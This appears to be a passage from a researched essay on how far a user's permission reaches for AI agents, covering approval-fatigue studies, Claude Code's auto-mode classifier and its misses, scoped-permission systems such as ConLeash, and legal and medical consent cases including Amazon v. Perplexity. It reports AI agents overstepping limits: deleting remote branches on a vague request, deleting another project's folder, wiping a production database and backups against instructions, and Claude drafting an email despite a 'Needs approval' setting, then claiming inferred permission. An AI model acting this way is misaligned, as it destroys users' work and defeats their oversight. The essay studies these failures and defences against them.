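Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed. They blocked about 17 per cent of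 dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic conducted this study of its own product and published it to support making the automated check the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they had none of their own work to lose. Programmers working on their own files might be more careful.

Independent research also finds that people approve things they shouldn't, though how often varies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who reviewed actions one at a time accepted 96 of 238 overreaching requests (40.3 per cent). They stopped the other 60 per cent or so, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The simulated day had only 18 actions, which gave them less time to fall into a habit.

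*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The rate among the other developers was 67 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers. Still, the results suggest that developers who carefully review an agent's code can approve its actions, such as reading a file of passwords, without looking closely.

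Paying more attention to a prompt would not help much if it left out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Typically, it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

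### What a tired answer is worth

These figures change the earlier sum about a robot and a box of old papers, in which acting without asking was worth 1 and asking was worth 7 if the owner always answered correctly. Now suppose that she approves every good act but stops only a share c of the bad ones. Leaving aside the burden of the interruption, asking is worth:

1 + (7 − 1) × c = 1 + 6c

| Who answers | Bad acts stopped | Worth of asking |
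|---|---|---|
| An owner who never errs | 100% | 7.0 |
| The automated check, if it allows every good act | 89% | 6.3 |
| People supervising the simulated day | 59.7% | 4.6 |
| Paid testers, early in a session | 17% | 2.0 |
| Paid testers overall | 13.6% | 1.8 |
| Paid testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 1.3 |

If each interruption reduces the payoff by 0.5, asking is worthwhile early in the session, when it gains about 1.0, but not after 50 prompts, when it gains only 0.3. Every needless question makes later ones less useful, so a designer who adds prompts to be safe may end up with a user who approves almost every action.

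The automated check comes out ahead in the sum, but the sum measures only how well the owner's interests are served. Under the consent rule, a check can't waive her claim to the papers and can at most assess whether she has already waived it. Her own reflexive click has a different defect, because she outwardly consents without knowing what she is permitting.

### Rules that users set to stop the questions

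Many users respond to the prompts by switching them off. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands. Many of these rules are extremely broad. Allowing any Python program, for example, is in practice much the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

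These settings are hard to read as considered decisions about what an agent should do. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that permission systems should not treat it as a stable preference. They also want users to be able to say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach, since an agent told only "no" can still try the same thing another way.

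In Yan's experiment, the group that set four rules before the simulated day began blocked less overreach than people who were asked to approve each act. Among the first 94 participants, the difference was 25 percentage points, though only 16 of them had written rules. When the rules referred an overreaching act back to the people who wrote them, those people approved it 66.8 per cent of the time. This counts against the idea that users who have stated their limits will then enforce them, but it doesn't show that writing rules made people careless, because the rules also determined which acts they saw.

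### "Clean up old branches"

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. A second AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, then decides whether to allow the action. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as a configuration for handling medical data.

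The check has to decide what the user's words cover. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and programmers keep local branches on their own computers and remote ones on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

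Deleting branches is one way to clean them up, so the agent's action fit the wording of the request. But the user had not said which branches were old or whether she meant the remote ones, and she may have wanted to delete only her local copies. The agent settled both questions itself and then did something irreversible. This is Lewis's problem about the slave's day off. Some of the branches may also have belonged to colleagues, in which case even a precise instruction from the user might not have been enough, because she could not consent on their behalf.

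Anthropic treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction. For actions that are checked, this is close to requiring strong permission. Some actions are never checked, such as reading files or editing those inside the project, where the user can usually undo a change.

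In an earlier test, the check missed about nine of 52 real overreaching acts (17 per cent). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated a loosely related approval as covering the act. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to the code), and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar before.

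With so few acts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic also used these acts to tune the check, so the result may overstate how well the check works. Its engineers found no change to the check's instructions that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good. They called auto mode a great improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

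Later evidence from real use is more favourable to auto mode, though less direct. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

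### Several answers in place of yes or no

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that adapt an agent's permissions to individual users. The systems tend to aim for little user effort, formally precise rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement, but none fully achieves all three. Five predict what the user would permit without taking explicit instructions, and only six clearly let the user change or revoke a permission later.

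Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These did better on changing permissions, but they tended either to ask constantly or to give the user little control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users couldn't grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permissions to set. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created one without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request, although choosing that setting had already indicated that inferred consent wasn't enough. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

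One newer proposal changes the question that users have to answer. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, a program that stands between an agent and tools such as email or a file system. It describes each act by four features:

> φ = ⟨source, destination, sensitivity, effects⟩

The source is where the data comes from and the destination is where it goes. Sensitivity marks whether the data is private, and the effects include reading, writing and deleting. Each feature has an order from narrower to broader. One file is narrower than its folder, for instance, and reading is narrower than reading and deleting. Together these orders form a lattice, a structure in which one permission can contain another. An act φ falls within a permission φ′ only if it is no broader in any of the four:

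> φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

Suppose a sales assistant's agent wants to look up a price. ConLeash offers her several scopes, such as the current file or the whole sales folder, and she chooses the folder. She has now permitted the agent to read non-sensitive files there and use them in its own work. Its next requests turn out as follows:

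| Request | Feature that goes too far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another price list in the folder | None | Goes ahead |
| Search her whole home directory | Source | Asks her |
| Delete an old price list | Effects | Asks her |
| Email a price list to a customer | Destination | Asks her |

In ConLeash, permission passes only from broader acts to narrower ones. Allowing a folder allows every file in it, but allowing one file never allows the folder. This prevents the runaway inference that caused problems in deontic logic. If the narrowest rules that cover an act conflict, ConLeash asks the user instead of deriving a contradiction. The user can also state prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients, and no later permission overrides them.

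In the case of the branches, a similar system could have stopped before the deletion and asked the user whether to delete one named branch, the local branches or the remote ones, so the agent wouldn't have had to guess.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 action sequences that they had reviewed after a language model generated them. It made the right decision at 98.2 per cent of steps. They then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash detected 278 of them, and Claude Code's auto mode detected six. In one case that auto mode missed, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another.

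The comparison is weaker evidence against auto mode than it seems. Li and colleagues identified the 291 acts using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, while auto mode checks for dangerous acts, and many of the 291 may have been harmless. But the deleted folder shows why a consent rule can't rely on danger alone. Deleting a folder is routine, but this deletion was wrong because of whose project the folder was in and what the user had agreed to.

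Sixteen people also tried ConLeash. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3 per cent of their decisions, compared with 13.3 per cent when the only lasting option covered a whole tool, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. These results show that people like and use scoped options, but not that these options stop more harmful acts. Yan measured how well harmful acts were stopped, and found that rules set in advance did badly.

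ConLeash also relies on a language model to translate each act into the four features, so a mistranslation can lead to a wrong decision even if ConLeash applies its rules strictly. It can't yet express a time limit such as "only for today", and it failed to interpret one participant's instruction, "don't touch my photos".

### Permission that shrinks when conditions change

A permission can also become outdated while the agent is still acting on it. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever the evidence or conditions that justified it change. The user sets a limit that the agent can never exceed. Within that limit, the agent's authority can shrink, for example when a market becomes unusually volatile, and recover when conditions improve.

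In Shajari's example, an agent receives authorisation to place a trade, and the order waits in a queue. The system labels that authorisation with version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version number rises to 42. The program guarding the exchange rejects the order because it carries the old number, even though nobody edited a rule or withdrew a permission. The order then needs authorisation under the new limit.

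This extends the usage control that could stop an analysis of Maya's running records at midnight. It would also work for the hospital patient who changes her mind while a robot is fetching her medicine, if her refusal raised the version number in time. Shajari has tested the system only with a simulated broker, and acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee it would work in other fields.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) addresses how agents pass work to one another. It treats each delegation as a contract with conditions. For example, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network. The scope has to narrow at each handover. An agent that may edit proposals but not budgets can let a second agent edit one proposal, but can't give it access to the budgets.

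### What the developers tell their models

All these systems restrain an agent from outside, but developers also train their models to restrain themselves and publish documents describing the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) lists staying within bounds and controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) likewise asks Claude to stay within what it has been asked and authorised to do.

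The companies' approaches differ more over instructions that leave something out. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says an agent should fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the world. Anthropic's automated check treats details the agent chose as unauthorised by default. If a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, the agent might reasonably decide which ones are old under OpenAI's wording, as long as it avoids deleting anything it can't restore. Under Anthropic's approach, it should not delete the batch until the user has said more. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Anthropic's check also lets routine work through.

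Neither document can guarantee that a model will comply. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. Li and colleagues describe a Claude-powered coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its instructions explicitly prohibited destructive operations. No confirmation prompt appeared, so nobody could refuse the deletion before it happened.

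## The wrong ear and the shopping agent: how far permission reaches in law

Courts were working out how far a permission reaches long before coding agents existed. In a leading American case, a woman named Mohr consulted an ear specialist in St. Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear. He found a large hole in the eardrum and a polyp behind it, and advised her to have the polyp and some diseased bones removed. She agreed after discussing it with her family doctor. The specialist had also looked at her left ear but couldn't see enough for a full diagnosis, and she went to the hospital believing it was healthy.

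Once Mohr was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear again and found it in a worse state than the right, with dead bone in the wall of the middle ear. The disease in the right ear was less serious than he had expected. He showed the left ear to her family doctor, Davis, who was there at her request and confirmed the diagnosis. The surgeon then operated skilfully on the left ear instead. Mohr claimed the operation had greatly impaired her hearing, and she sued for assault and battery. A jury awarded her $14,322.50, but the trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial.

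In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), the surgeon argued on appeal that the patient had no case. Justice Brown disagreed, and compared her agreement to a contract that authorised the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further".

The surgeon claimed that Davis had consented on Mohr's behalf by not objecting. But Mohr had asked Davis to come because she was afraid of the anaesthetic, and nothing showed that she had authorised him to agree to a different operation. The surgeon also claimed that the disease in the left ear was an emergency. Brown accepted that a doctor may treat an unconscious casualty without asking, and may extend an operation if he unexpectedly finds a danger to the patient's life or health. But the surgeon had found the disease by examining the left ear separately, after deciding that the planned operation was unnecessary, and the evidence didn't settle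 whether treatment could wait.

The surgeon's last argument was that a skilful operation without malice couldn't be battery. Brown replied that a criminal prosecution required unlawful intent, but a civil claim did not. The surgeon's good faith and the benefit of the operation were relevant only to how much he owed her.

The Minnesota court left it to a jury to decide whether Mohr had impliedly consented. It held that if she hadn't, and there was no emergency, the operation was assault and battery. Justice Lewis repeated this in a second *Mohr v. Williams* (1906). In *Throne v. Wandell* (1921), Wisconsin's highest court followed the Minnesota decision, and Justice Doerfler called such an operation a "technical assault".

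### What consent covers and what it can't excuse

In civil law, consent is a defence to battery, which is unlawful touching, and to trespass, which includes entering someone's land. In American courts, consent covers the act a person agreed to and any substantially similar act. If Mohr's surgeon had removed the same bones from her right ear through a slightly different cut, that would probably have been similar enough. The same operation on her other ear fell outside her consent because she had weighed the risks of surgery on only the right one, though a surgeon might think this operation even more similar to the one she agreed to. Similarity therefore depends on what the person was deciding about, which an observer can't determine from the physical act alone.

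Trespass works in much the same way. A dinner guest may go into the kitchen for a glass of water but may not go upstairs and read the host's letters. If the host asks her to leave, she has to go.

Consent excuses less in criminal law. A boxer's consent protects an opponent who breaks his nose within the rules, and a patient's consent protects her surgeon. But the victim's consent is generally no defense for someone who kills or seriously injures another person. On Healey's account, the victim can waive only her own claims, and the criminal law also protects the public.

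### Permission to use a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main American law against hacking. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. Offenders can be prosecuted, and their victims can sue them.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not exceeded his authorised access when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he could search for his work. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that under the court's test, people exceed their access if they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not if they look at permitted information for an improper purpose.

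The Supreme Court's definition of authorised access in *Van Buren* is a much cruder idea of scope than the one in medicine, where the purpose of a touch can put it outside a patient's consent. Suppose a woman gives a friend the password to her mailbox so that he can find a receipt, and he reads her love letters. He has gone beyond what she agreed to, but if every message was open to him, he has probably not exceeded authorised access under *Van Buren*. The court had a good reason to draw the line there, since a test of purpose could make criminals of people who do personal errands on a work computer. But an AI system that used this definition of scope would treat itself as free to read everything it could open.

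An earlier case concerned whose permission counts. Power Ventures ran a website that connected to people's Facebook accounts using passwords they gave it voluntarily. Facebook told the company to stop, but it continued. In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that this was unauthorised access. According to Mondaq, the court decided that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have given that third party their passwords.

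A Facebook user decides who reads the messages in her account, but Facebook owns the computers that store them. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Power Ventures needed permission from both, and Facebook had refused.

### How the Comet assistant shops

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user asks it to find running shoes on Amazon. It works like this:

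1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what her browser is showing.
2. It sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse them and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. Her browser follows the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The appeal judges said the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs directions from the user as well as from Perplexity's servers (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

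Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of the parts of the site that customers log in to, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's agents. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon set up a technical barrier in August 2025 and sued that November. Its complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

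On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but not Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She relied on the Power Ventures decision. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order eight days later while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

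### Who entered Amazon's computers

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Stockopedia reported. He suggested that one might see the user as handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

The judges chose a different analogy on 4 August and cancelled the injunction, because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. They treated the Assistant as a tool, however advanced, and the customer as the person using it. Her browser sent every request to Amazon, and the Assistant helped her navigate.

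This let the court distinguish the Power Ventures case without overruling it. Power Ventures had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the judges in 2016 had focused on authorisation, assuming with little analysis that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. The panel also considered a case about a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers, which did not count as access. The Assistant did more than that extension, but neither company's own servers communicated with the platform.

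The judges also applied the rule of lenity, which tells courts to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's interpretation might make criminals of people who merely used an AI browser. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks where the decision leaves those users. The court's concern for them is reasonable, but if they are the ones accessing Amazon, they are also the obvious people for the company to sue.

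Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Can a customer's permission override Amazon's refusal?

On the evidence it had, the Ninth Circuit decided who was accessing Amazon's computers, but it did not decide whether a customer can authorise a company that Amazon has refused. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with customers.

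Perplexity's best argument is that a customer who may shop on Amazon may also choose the tools that help her do it. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity told the court the Assistant acts no differently from a person using a browser. A blind customer's screen reader also interprets Amazon's pages for her, and few people would say that its maker needs Amazon's consent. Perplexity says Amazon's real objection is that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. If that is right, Amazon is defending its revenue rather than a boundary around its site, and customers don't wrong a shop by ignoring its advertisements.

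Amazon's best argument is that the customer can decide only about what is hers. She can accept the risk of sending pictures of her account to Perplexity, but she can't accept, on Amazon's behalf, the risk of running a shop for automated visitors that Amazon can't tell from people. Amazon had refused access clearly and repeatedly, and it said of Perplexity's entry that using "code rather than a lockpick makes it no less unlawful", according to the complaint quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). The alleged update in August strengthens this argument, because a company that builds a way round a barrier can hardly say that it misunderstood the refusal.

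Comparing the shopping agent to a screen reader or to a lockpick gives opposite answers, and so do comparisons with buildings. A tenant can usually have visitors her landlord dislikes, but a gym member can't bring in a friend whom the gym has banned. Amazon's shop seems closer to the gym, since customers have no lease and enter on Amazon's terms. But the gym comparison better supports a right to set conditions on entry than it does treating every broken condition as hacking. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* similarly argues that the CFAA was not designed for breaches of contract.

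Breaching a contract can still be expensive. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the company hiQ had not accessed LinkedIn without authorisation by collecting public profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon has since relied more on its contracts. In September it blocked Muse, a personal AI agent made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Most customers have probably never read those conditions, so Amazon is enforcing its refusal with the kind of agreement that the students gave to NameDrop.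 But Amazon needs that agreement only to hold customers to a promise not to use such agents, because it can refuse agents access to its own computers without customers' consent.

By the start of December 2026, Amazon and Meta were discussing a deal to give Muse access to Amazon, according to AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency*. The talks reportedly depend on search results and advertising. If they succeed, Muse will have permission from both the customer and Amazon, and nobody will need to decide whether the customer's permission alone would have been enough.

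### Later claims about the same assistant

Constantin reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence about Perplexity's own servers contradicts. The August ruling depended on which computers had communicated with which, so new evidence about the servers could lead to a different result under the same law.

*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable. An employee who opens Amazon's site is a person under the CFAA, so the court's reasoning about tools wouldn't protect Perplexity from that claim. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on or about 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the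 lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Whether those claims can succeed is still undecided.

### When the agent does something else

The August ruling fits an assistant that does what its user asked. Suppose instead that a woman asks it to compare running shoes and it buys a pair. Her browser sent the order from her own account, so by the court's reasoning she accessed Amazon herself. She is allowed to buy things there, so nothing was off limits in *Van Buren*'s sense. But she agreed only to a comparison, and the purchase went beyond her consent just as the operation went beyond Mohr's. If the assistant is only a tool, the purchase looks like her own act, which makes it hard even to describe what went wrong.

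A departure from the user's instructions is harder still to deal with when it affects someone else. Suppose the browser has kept the password to her former employer's Amazon account, which she is no longer allowed to use, and the assistant logs in while looking for a discount. The CFAA requires intentional access by a person, and she neither asked for this nor knew about it. The assistant isn't a person. Perplexity's servers sent the instruction to log in, but they didn't contact Amazon, and nobody at Perplexity chose that step. If the court's premises applied here, they might mean that no one had intentionally accessed the employer's account.

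The court didn't consider such a case and might well decide it differently. The user's request explains why the assistant went to Amazon, but the instruction to use the old password came only from Perplexity's servers. That is a reason to hold Perplexity responsible for using the password, even if the user is responsible for the rest of the visit. Perplexity has already argued that automatically responding to users' prompts is not intentional access, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026). Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users, and to treat the provider as the actor once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined.

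Civil law is better suited to the problem, because a negligence claim doesn't require that anyone intended the harm. The employer could argue that Perplexity should have prevented its assistant from trying saved passwords on accounts the user hadn't mentioned. The user could make a similar argument about the shoes. The Ninth Circuit left claims like these open.

A machine that follows the consent rule can't wait for courts to settle who is to blame. If it treated everything it did as its user's act, it would wrongly count every permission the user holds as its own. It has to determine whether Amazon's permission to a customer covers her use of an agent, and Amazon says it doesn't. It also has to know which decisions the customer has left to it. Davis was in the operating room at Mohr's request, but she hadn't given him authority to agree to surgery on her other ear. Likewise, an assistant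 using a customer's account at her request may have no authority to click "I agree" when the shop changes its terms.

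## Patients and trial participants who sign without understanding

A person can be entitled to click "I agree" and still not know what she is agreeing to. Courts have worked on this problem in medicine since the 1950s. Martin Salgo, a 55-year-old with cramping pains in his legs, entered a Stanford hospital in January 1954 so that doctors could look for a blockage in his main artery. They put him to sleep, pushed a needle through his back into the artery and injected a liquid that shows up on X-rays. The next morning he found his legs paralysed, and they never recovered. His doctors admitted that they hadn't explained the possible dangers.

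In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), Justice Bray of the California Court of Appeal wrote that a doctor breaches his duty if he withholds facts that a patient needs for an intelligent consent, or plays down known dangers to get the patient to agree. But Bray also worried that listing every remote risk might frighten an anxious patient out of fairly safe surgery, so he allowed doctors some discretion, "consistent with the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent". He didn't say how a doctor could exercise that discretion and still disclose fully. He overturned Salgo's $213,355 award on a separate ground, that the trial judge had wrongly told the jury to infer negligence from what had happened.

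### What a doctor has to tell

Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist at the FBI, had severe back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, proposed to remove part of a vertebra but didn't mention that about 1 per cent of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered, "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches nine years later. Spence testified that warning patients was bad practice because it might put them off surgery they needed.

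When the D.C. Circuit decided *Canterbury v. Spence* in 1972, most American courts used a professional standard, under which a doctor had to disclose a risk only if doctors customarily did so. Judge Robinson doubted that any real custom existed. He also thought that whether to run a risk was the patient's choice and often not a medical question. But he wouldn't require surgeons to disclose whatever a patient might later call important, since they could hardly know what that would be. He settled on a reasonable-patient standard, under which a doctor must disclose a risk if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, as far as the doctor knows or should know that position.

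The British courts moved later. Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and the risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck in a vaginal birth was 9 to 10 per cent. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her this, although Montgomery had said more than once that the baby's size worried her. McLellan thought serious injury very unlikely. She also testified that if she raised the subject, most women would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was against their interests. The baby's shoulder got stuck. He lost some or all of his oxygen for 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy.

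In the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), Lord Kerr and Lord Reed held that Dr McLellan should have told Nadine Montgomery about the risk of shoulder dystocia. They added a particular-patient standard to the reasonable-patient one, so a doctor must also disclose a risk if she knows, or should know, that this patient is likely to consider it significant. Suppose an operation leaves a small scar behind the ear, and the patient has told her surgeon that she dreads scars. Under the professional standard, he may keep quiet if responsible surgeons would. He probably may under the reasonable-patient standard too, if few people in her position would care. The particular-patient standard requires him to tell her, because he knows that she does.

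The judges added that a doctor doesn't meet this duty by bombarding a patient with technical details, or by routinely demanding her signature. A patient may decline to hear about the risks. A doctor may keep a risk from her if hearing about it would seriously damage her health, but not to prevent a choice the doctor thinks unwise.

Doctors still control part of what patients hear. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, only four of which the doctor considers reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports ruling out the other six, the doctor needn't mention them. This spares the patient a lot of useless information, but she may never learn which treatments the doctor left out.

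The courts also describe the wrong differently. The D.C. Circuit held that uninformed consent doesn't authorise an operation, which makes the operation a battery, though Canterbury had sued too late for that claim and had to rely on negligence. In Montgomery's case, Lady Hale quoted a textbook that distinguishes the information a patient needs to consent from the information a doctor must give to avoid negligence. On this view, a patient can validly consent even though her doctor wrongs her by telling her too little. The consent rule for a machine would have to specify which view applies. If the machine left out an important risk, it would lose its permission to act on the D.C. Circuit's view, but on Lady Hale's it would keep the permission and have broken another duty.

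### Four abilities

Doctors usually describe the capacity to consent as four abilities. *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* traces these to American court rulings of the 1980s. The most widely used test is an interview called the MacCAT-T, devised by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum. The interviewer explains the patient's illness, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, then asks questions and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2. The table combines the definitions in *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* with the average scores of 76 people in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*.

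| Ability | What the patient has to do | Average score with Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Put the information into her own words | 3.5 out of 6 |
| Appreciation | Recognise that it applies to her | 2.7 out of 4 |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and their consequences | 3.7 out of 8 |
| Expressing a choice | State a clear decision | 1.8 out of 2 |

Nearly everyone could say what they wanted, but they averaged only 0.7 out of 2 points on the benefits and risks of treatment. A clear "yes" is therefore poor evidence of the other three abilities. The disease also affects some abilities more than others. In *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, patients scored significantly below healthy people only on understanding.

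Appreciation is the hardest of the four abilities to detect from a conversation about facts. A severely depressed man may correctly repeat that a drug helps most people but be certain that nothing could help him. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes an early study of 92 people in hospital with depression. Twenty-two had impaired understanding, appreciation or reasoning, and half of those 22 had impaired appreciation.

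The interviewer assesses how a patient reaches a decision, not whether it is a good one. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* points out that the test's manual sets no pass mark or total score, so someone still has to judge whether a patient's answers are good enough. *Autonomy*, a chapter on bioethics, argues that this judgement should concern one decision at a time, because people have a right to make any decision they can make well enough, and some decisions are harder than others. A woman might be able to decide about a blood test but not about joining a complicated drug trial. On this argument, the ability she needs depends on how difficult the decision is, not how dangerous it is. For example, refusing an oxygen mask may be fatal but is easy to understand.

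### What people who sign understand

Most people who join clinical trials have the capacity to consent, but many don't understand how the trial works. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance, and some participants may get a placebo, a dummy treatment. In 1982 Appelbaum and his colleagues Loren Roth and Charles Lidz coined the term "therapeutic misconception" for the belief that doctors in a trial choose each participant's treatment for that person's benefit, as they would in ordinary care.

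Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of what participants understood:

| What participants had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could leave at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| What a placebo was | 53.3% |
| That chance decided their treatment | 52.1% |

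Tam and colleagues found that only 54.9 per cent of participants could name at least one risk, and that the results hadn't improved in 30 years. They also found that 62.4 per cent had no therapeutic misconception, but their definition of it, not realising that the treatment might fail, was narrower than Appelbaum's. In *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial*, a number of patients thought that doctors had assigned them to a group after assessing their condition. A patient who believes this may know that treatment can fail and still misunderstand why she is getting it.

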